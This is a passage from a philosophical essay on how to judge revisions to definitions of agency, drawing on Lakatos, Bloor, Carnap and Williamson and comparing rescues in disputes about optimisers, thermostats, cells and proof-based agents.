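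A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three requirements. It builds its own membrane, spends energy on swimming, and will die if it doesn't feed. If it swam towards something sweet that it couldn't digest, it would make a mistake by its own standard. The ball on a spring fails the second requirement, since swapping the inside and the outside changes nothing. The sorting program fails the third, because an unsorted list is a failure only for the person who wanted it sorted. The requirements therefore support Levin's extension of agency to single cells. Tissues are a harder case because it isn't obvious whether the norms belong to the tissue or to the animal.

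These requirements come from a tradition that *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* calls autonomy theories, and were not invented to exclude lists and springs. They owe much to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's idea that a living system continually produces its own parts. The definition is under-inclusive, because a robot that plans well but doesn't maintain itself is not an agent, however competently it pursues what its makers want. Jaeger (2023) draws a similar line between organisms and algorithms. Readers who want to know what a capable machine will do may find that the definition leaves out the systems that interest them.

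Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to make the biological idea exact. He works with simple artificial universes, such as the Game of Life, in which the same laws apply everywhere, and asks which patterns in them count as individuals. His answer is that every part of the pattern must make every other part more probable. For a pattern x and a way of dividing it into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, one calculates

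log₂ [ p(x) ÷ ( p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … ) ].

Suppose two halves of a pattern each occur with probability ¼ and occur together with probability ⅛. If they were independent, they would occur together with probability 1/16, so the score is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Biehl takes the lowest score over all divisions, and the pattern is an individual if this lowest score is positive. The idea is that half an organism is much rarer than a whole one, so where we find one half we can expect the other.

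Friston's blanket, at least in its 2013 form, picks out a thing at one moment, so we must still decide which thing at the next moment is the same one. In the Game of Life, for example, small shapes called gliders move across the grid, and if two collide and one comes out, it isn't clear which of the two it is. Biehl's patterns avoid this problem because they already extend through time. However, he expects that the computation will be unfeasible for large systems without major approximations, and his worked examples contain only two variables.

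Soap bubbles also pass the test. Biehl accepts this because he uses the test only to find individuals, and an agent must also perceive, act and pursue goals. He defines perception and action but leaves goals for later. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* instead searches artificial universes for structures that hold together and change their interactions with the environment to preserve themselves. A soap bubble holds together but doesn't change its interactions to preserve itself, so self-maintenance might supply the missing norm. A formal definition would still have to distinguish a structure that is preserving itself from one that has merely lasted.

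## How to tell a refinement from intuition-fitting

Requiring an agent to maintain itself excludes soap bubbles, which merely last. A biologist might add this requirement because it explains how an action can go well or badly for an organism, while someone else might add it only to exclude soap bubbles. Both definitions would have the same wording, so we can't judge the change just by reading the new definition and checking whether we agree with what it counts as an agent.

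### Lakatos's labels and their critics

Lakatos's labels, such as monster-barring and lemma-incorporation, don't settle whether a change to a definition is good. As Pi's defence of Delta showed, the same move can count as narrowing a concept or as keeping it. Hubinger and colleagues required an optimiser to search internally. This barred the bottle cap if "optimiser" originally meant anything that makes an outcome more likely, but kept the original concept if it meant something that looks for good options. The labels are also a poor guide to the quality of a move. Richens and colleagues restricted their theorem to agents with goals beyond the next step, which is exception-barring in form, but they also proved a second theorem to check that the restriction was necessary.

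Lakatos himself didn't settle on a label for one of his clearest examples. In 1821 Cauchy stated a theorem about adding up infinitely many continuous functions, which are roughly those whose graphs have no jumps. If the running total approaches a definite value at every point, Cauchy claimed, the final sum is continuous too. As Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, recounts, Joseph Fourier had already studied a series that seems to refute this:

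sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − ¼ sin 4x + …

Each term is a smooth wave. The sum is x/2 for every x between −π and π, so it climbs to about 1.57 as x approaches π, but at π itself it is 0. In 1826 Niels Abel called such series exceptions and restricted himself to a class for which he could prove definite results. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the fault in Cauchy's proof. The proof requires a single number of terms that brings the running total close to the final sum at every point. No number works for Fourier's series, because the running total is always continuous and equal to 0 at π, so just to the left of π it is still near 0 while the final sum is near 1.57. Seidel added the missing condition, now called uniform convergence, to the theorem.

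This looks like perfect lemma-incorporation. But in a later essay, Lakatos proposed that Cauchy had in mind a number line that also contains infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary fraction. If the running total must also settle down at points infinitely close to π, Fourier's series doesn't meet Cauchy's condition, so the theorem was true all along and didn't need Seidel's repair. Feferman objects that Cauchy explained infinitesimals as ordinary variables that shrink towards 0. Whatever Cauchy meant, uniform convergence is a good concept, because mathematicians also need it for other basic theorems, such as those about swapping a limit and an integral.

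Feferman also doubted that Lakatos had found a general logic of mathematical discovery. Lakatos credited the method of proofs and refutations to Seidel, so he can say little about how mathematicians made progress before 1847. Mathematicians took up imaginary numbers and points at infinity without being forced to by a counterexample, and they developed group theory and linear algebra to organise large parts of their subject. Lakatos's conjectures all have the form "all A are B", but mathematicians often want to know whether something exists. Corfield (2009), in *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, agrees that the method is too narrow and says it would not do justice to his colleagues' discussions of new kinds of geometrical space. Aberdein (2019), in *Mathematical Monsters*, warns that even Lakatos's footnotes take some liberties with the history.

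These objections matter less for agency, where most disputes do begin with a counterexample to a claim about all agents. *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics* (Mormann, 2002) also extends Lakatos's ideas into a broader account, in which mathematicians make progress by varying their concepts.

Feferman raises a more serious objection here. He points out that Lakatos gives examples of improvement but no criterion for it, and he thinks ordinary logic can supply one. Suppose the steps of a proof that all A are B do not guarantee B. We then look for a condition C that makes the argument valid, and restrict the theorem to things that are both A and C. This describes Seidel's repair accurately. But logic does not limit what C can be, so we could choose B itself. "Everything that is both A and B is B" has a flawless proof, and it is Def. P in another form. We can therefore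 use logic to check that a repair is complete, but not to judge whether it was worth making.

### Bloor's social explanation

Bloor, in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus* (1978), looked for the reasons for these responses in the mathematicians' surroundings. He took his theory from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who studied how societies treat things that don't fit their categories. She argued, for example, that Leviticus forbids eating pigs because they have cloven hooves but don't chew the cud. She classified societies by how sharply they separate members from outsiders and by how elaborate their internal ranks are. Bloor matched each combination with a response to counterexamples.

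| Boundary with outsiders | Internal ranks | Response that Bloor predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Monster-barring |
| Strong | Strong | Monster-adjustment and exception-barring |
| Weak | Strong | Theorem and counterexample simply coexist |
| Weak | Weak | Proofs and refutations |

A small group under threat treats an anomaly as an intruder, whereas a large, stable institution accommodates it. In a competitive society, people gain by using anomalies to produce something new. Bloor noted that Prussian ministries had taken over university appointments and begun to judge candidates by their publications, so that by 1840 professors were competing to make discoveries. Seidel's paper followed in 1847, but Seidel worked in Munich, in Bavaria, and Bloor admits that his evidence covers only Prussia.

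John Worrall, one of the editors of Lakatos's book, replied in 1979 that people in the same surroundings can think very differently. He quoted Henri Poincaré's remark that Charles Hermite and Joseph Bertrand had the same education and the same influences, "and yet what a difference!" Bloor had already noticed a similar problem, since all of Lakatos's pupils sit in one classroom, and suggested that the theory might apply to the overall style of a body of knowledge, not to individuals. Aberdein adds that Douglas later allowed for people who react against their culture. This answers Worrall, but a theory that lets people either follow their culture or rebel against it fits almost any mathematician. The researchers who argued about bottle caps and twitching robots also shared surroundings, since they read and answered one another's posts, yet between them they tried nearly every method in Lakatos's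 list.

Even if Bloor is right about why people respond to counterexamples as they do, we can still ask whether they responded well. De Jonquières's clause about cutting planes excludes dented solids that satisfy Euler's formula, whatever sort of institution he belonged to. Bloor would probably deny that we can separate the two questions so neatly. He thinks being a counterexample is a status that, like a knighthood, exists only because people confer it, and that mathematics is whatever emerges from their negotiations.

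A useful test of a definition should depend as far as possible on facts that aren't open to negotiation. People can dispute whether a picture frame is a polyhedron, but once they agree what to count, 16 − 32 + 16 is 0. Similarly, they may never agree whether the Sokoban network is an agent, but it did solve the board forty squares wide.

### Where a clause comes from

Lakatos's contrast between Beta and the Teacher suggests one test, which is whether someone derived the new clause from an argument that the counterexample damaged or only from the counterexample. Seidel's condition passes because we can point to the line of Cauchy's proof that needs it. A clause that passes will often also exclude cases that nobody had in mind, because the same step of the argument fails for them.

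People can also find an argument for a clause after adding it. Nesov added the chicken rule to stop a proof-based agent from taking 5 dollars instead of 10, and Benson-Tilsen later found an argument for it. An argument is no worse for coming later, but the rule inherits its weaknesses. Benson-Tilsen's theorem assumes that the agent works out what would happen by using arithmetic's "if", which is the assumption that caused the original problem.

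Lakatos's description of his method contains a partial remedy. Its fifth step, in the version Corfield quotes, is to check whether the new concept also occurs in the proofs of other theorems. Uniform convergence did, but the chicken rule has so far been useful only for agents that reason about themselves by proof.

Failing this test isn't fatal either. Nobody extracted the concept of a group from a broken proof, and it has served mathematicians very well.

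### New consequences

Scientists call a change to a theory *ad hoc* if its only purpose is to save the theory from a refutation. In 1846 astronomers explained the irregular orbit of Uranus by proposing another planet, and found Neptune close to where they had calculated it should be. Some astronomers later explained Mercury's irregular orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet they named Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The two changes were equally reasonable when astronomers proposed them, but differed in whether astronomers then found the planet.

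Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, based his account of science on this difference. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the assumptions around it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), the programme is progressive if each new theory predicts facts that its predecessor did not and some of these predictions come true, and degenerating otherwise. Lakatos also called a change ad hoc if it gained its new predictions only by attaching an unrelated claim to the theory.

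A definition predicts nothing by itself, so we have to look at what people can work out with it. Because researchers thought of a network as searching, they strengthened particular connections and correctly expected it to play better on larger boards. We should also ask whether someone who rejected the new definition would have made the same prediction, as with the patches of flatworm cells.

It is hard to know how long to wait for a definition to produce results. If the earth moves round the sun, nearer stars should appear to shift slightly against more distant ones over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, astronomers didn't detect this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. Lakatos thought it could be reasonable to stay with a degenerating programme for a while, because it might recover, and he set no time limit. So it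 may be too early to reject a definition that has produced nothing so far, but its defenders should be able to describe the kind of result they are waiting for.

### Whether anything could count against it

Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if we can specify observations that would prove it wrong. By analogy, we can ask what would count against a revised definition of agency. If nothing would, as with Def. P, we learn nothing from the absence of counterexamples.

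The test is too strict when applied to a definition alone. No case refutes the definition of uniform convergence, because it only names a property. Even with Newton's laws, we can't predict what we will see in the sky until we add the masses and positions of the planets, and scientists were right to protect those laws for a long time. We should therefore test a definition together with the claim that people use it to make. For example, no case can refute "An agent is whatever has a Markov blanket" as a stipulation, but a case could refute the claim that anything with a Markov blanket acts to keep itself in existence, as long as its supporters don't also stretch the meaning of "acts".

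Definitions that are relative to an observer pass only if we choose the target before watching the system.

### Explication and changing the subject

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. The new concept need only be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place. It should also be exact, fruitful (it should help us state general laws) and as simple as the other requirements allow. Temperature replaced "warm" in this way. A cellar can feel warm in winter and cool in summer even at the same temperature, and physicists were right to stop trying to match those feelings.

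On Carnap's view, a good definition of agency needn't agree with every verdict about thermostats, and we should judge it by its usefulness. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this may amount to changing the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocket knife, handy for many purposes, but that some purposes require a special tool.

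Strawson and Carnap are each right about some cases, depending on what the person wanted. Shah made Strawson's kind of complaint about defining agency by predictive success, because the arguments about AI risk concern situations nobody has observed. Ngo would reply, as Carnap might, that we can give up the single word and keep whichever exact traits prove useful.

The test is therefore whether the new definition still serves the purpose people had for the old one. It is easy to cheat by choosing the purpose afterwards, since nearly every definition is useful for something. Flint avoided this by stating that his concept applies to whole systems and doesn't pick out an optimiser within them, so readers who wanted to find the optimiser could see that they needed a different concept.

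### Fitting a definition to its cases

None of these tests uses the number of verdicts a definition gets right, which is how people usually defend one. Timothy Williamson's book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* explains why that number can mislead. *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (Williamson 2023), a draft chapter, begins with a scientist who draws a curve through measurements. If the equation has as many adjustable numbers as there are points, the curve can pass exactly through every point. But some of the measurements are wrong, and a curve that passes through those too swings up and down between the points and misses most new measurements. Scientists call this *overfitting* and usually prefer a simpler curve that misses a few points.

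Williamson thinks philosophers have overfitted their definitions for decades. A traditional definition of knowledge is justified true belief. If someone reads the correct time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago, her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most people say she doesn't know the time. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, and philosophers responded by amending the definition. They added conditions with "and" to exclude some cases and alternatives with "or" to include others. The definitions became so complicated that most speakers of English would struggle to understand them, and each still failed on new cases. Williamson compares this to a degenerating research programme.

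In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and colleagues criticised attempts to define what it is for one particular event to cause another. Philosophers test such definitions on small stories, such as one in which two children throw stones at a bottle and one stone gets there first. Glymour and colleagues pointed out that these stories are a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that stories with more causes raise new puzzles. They also saw no reason to treat philosophers' verdicts on the stories as authoritative. They left open whether a correct account exists, but denied that this method would find it.

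Agreeing on verdicts about particular cases does little to settle a definition of agency. Suppose we describe systems by five yes-or-no features: whether they correct disturbances, remember the past, search among options, represent a goal and maintain themselves. This gives 2⁵ = 32 kinds of case. A definition classifies each kind as an agent or not, so there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 possible definitions. If we agree on verdicts for ten kinds, 22 remain open, and 2²² = 4,194,304 definitions still fit those verdicts.

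For any of the 22 remaining kinds, exactly half of these definitions count it as an agent. Fitting all ten verdicts is therefore no evidence about the next case. If one of the ten verdicts is mistaken, the correct definition isn't among the four million. Adding a sixth feature to deal with some awkward case raises the number of kinds to 64, and the same ten verdicts then leave 2⁵⁴ definitions, over four billion times as many as before.

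A fit is more informative if we allow only simple definitions. A simple definition may require, forbid or ignore each of the five features, but may not contain "or". There are only 3⁵ = 243 such definitions. Ten verdicts can come out in 1,024 ways, and 243 definitions can match at most 243 of them. If the verdicts came from tossing a coin, the chance that some simple definition would fit all ten would be at most 24 per cent. With twenty verdicts, it would be at most about 1 in 4,300. A simple definition is therefore unlikely to fit twenty verdicts by chance, whereas some unrestricted definition was certain to fit them.

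Simplicity is hard to measure, as Williamson admits. A wave has only three adjustable numbers, but it can pass through all sorts of data if its peaks are packed closely enough. Complexity is also sometimes worthwhile. Around 1960 Saul Kripke added a set of possible worlds to the logic of necessity and possibility, which transformed the subject. The bottle cap shows only that a clause added to the definition of an optimiser must do more than deal with the cap, not that every longer definition is worse.

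### When a theory may overrule a verdict

If some verdicts are mistaken, a good definition should disagree with them. Brian Weatherson argued in *What Good Are Counterexamples?* (2003) that a simple and systematic theory can be correct even though it conflicts with some of our intuitions. On his view, a word can refer to an important property that fits most, but not all, of our use of the word. Knowledge might then be justified true belief, and the woman with the stopped clock would know the time. Williamson is sympathetic to the general idea. In another chapter, *Heuristics* (2023), he writes that there are "fool's counterexamples" just as there is fool's gold.

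The worry is that this lets anyone ignore any counterexample. Delta, for example, could have said that people who see a picture frame as a polyhedron have faulty intuitions. A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2025) raises a related objection to Williamson himself. The commenter accepts that speakers make occasional mistakes, but argues that a theory of language should explain a robust pattern of use instead of dismissing it as a mistake.

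Williamson sets four conditions for rejecting our verdict that the people in Gettier's cases lack knowledge. A defender of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief must say which mental shortcut misleads us, give independent evidence that we use it, and show how it produces the verdict. The defender must also explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief and not to something that fits our verdicts better. Williamson knows of no promising attempt to meet any of these conditions.

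Williamson also doubts that the old definition is as simple as it looks. Suppose you believe, with good reason, that Jones owns a Ford, but he doesn't. On the same grounds, you also believe that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. If Brown happens to be in Barcelona, this second belief is true and justified, so the definition counts it as knowledge. In simple formal models, anything the definition counts as knowledge is always some truth joined by "or" to something we justifiably believe. Williamson thinks an everyday word like "know" is unlikely to mean such an artificial mixture.

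The same conditions would make it harder to dismiss verdicts about agency. Suppose someone wants to overrule our reluctance to call a thermostat an agent, and suggests that we deny goals to anything whose workings we understand. Psychologists could test this by explaining an unfamiliar device to some people and not to others, then asking both groups whether it has goals. If the explanation made people less willing to say yes, that would come close to meeting the first three conditions. The person would still have to explain why "agent" covers thermostats when hardly anyone uses the word that way.

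There is also evidence that people make the opposite mistake and see agency where there is none. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving shapes, and nearly all the viewers described the triangles and the circle as living beings that chased and fought one another. This is some reason to distrust the impression that a sorted list was trying to get into order.

Letting a definition overrule a verdict makes a lucky fit more likely. If a definition may overrule one verdict out of ten, each of the 243 simple definitions is compatible with 11 sets of verdicts instead of one. That makes up to 2,673 sets, more than the 1,024 that exist, so the count no longer limits the chance of a lucky fit. With twenty verdicts, each definition is compatible with 21 sets, and the chance of a lucky fit is still at most 0.5 per cent. It is therefore reasonable to let a definition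 overrule an intuition once it has passed many tests, but not when it is new and was proposed to deal with a handful of examples.

### The seven disputes compared

The table applies the four tests to the main rescue in each dispute. Several of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Rescue | Does it come from an argument? | Do new results follow? | Could anything count against it? | Does it do its job? |
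|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap: require internal search | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Thermostat: include its designers in the agent | Yes | A few | Hardly anything | No |
| Observers: measure agency relative to a target | Yes | Yes | Yes, if we choose the target first | Partly |
| Twitching robot: give value only to final outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Five-and-ten: add the chicken rule | Yes | Yes, but it fails in new cases | Yes | No |
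| Lookup table: limit the storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | For testing, but not for defining |
| Cells and lists: widen "agent" | No | Not yet | Only if "goal" keeps its meaning | Partly |

The chicken rule shows that a proof may be worth little if we doubt its premises. Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives the rule a better justification than most clauses in these disputes have. But the aim was to say what the best choice is, so the rule's failures with other programs and at Troll Bridge should count for more than the theorem.

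Requiring search gives nearly the opposite results. On the first test alone, we might have dismissed it as a device for excluding caps, but it did well on the second with the Sokoban network. Since it also excludes the key collector, it is sensible to keep search as a well-defined trait of some optimisers and drop the claim that all optimisers search.

Including the thermostat's designers does well on the first test and badly on the third, because the two tests apply to different claims. Kenton and colleagues' argument supports the claim that a system's origins affect its incentives, which could turn out to be false for a given recommendation system. The argument doesn't support calling a thermostat and its designers a single agent.

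Whether the limit on storage counts as a refinement depends on what it is meant to do. It does well on every test when it is part of Shieber's claim about what we can learn from a long conversation. Block, however, was asking what intelligence is, and he would make Strawson's objection that Shieber has changed the subject. That objection would be correct, although Shieber made the change openly.

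Measuring agency relative to a target and giving value only to final outcomes both led to theorems that anyone can check. But people wanted to know whether future AI systems will have goals and act on them in unfamiliar situations, and answering that also requires evidence about how developers train those systems.

Widening "agent" to cover cells and sorting programs currently does worst. Its supporters could fairly reply, as Copernicus could have, that it is too early to judge, and Levin's approach has at least prompted experiments. But they still need a successful prediction that they could not have made using the concept of feedback.
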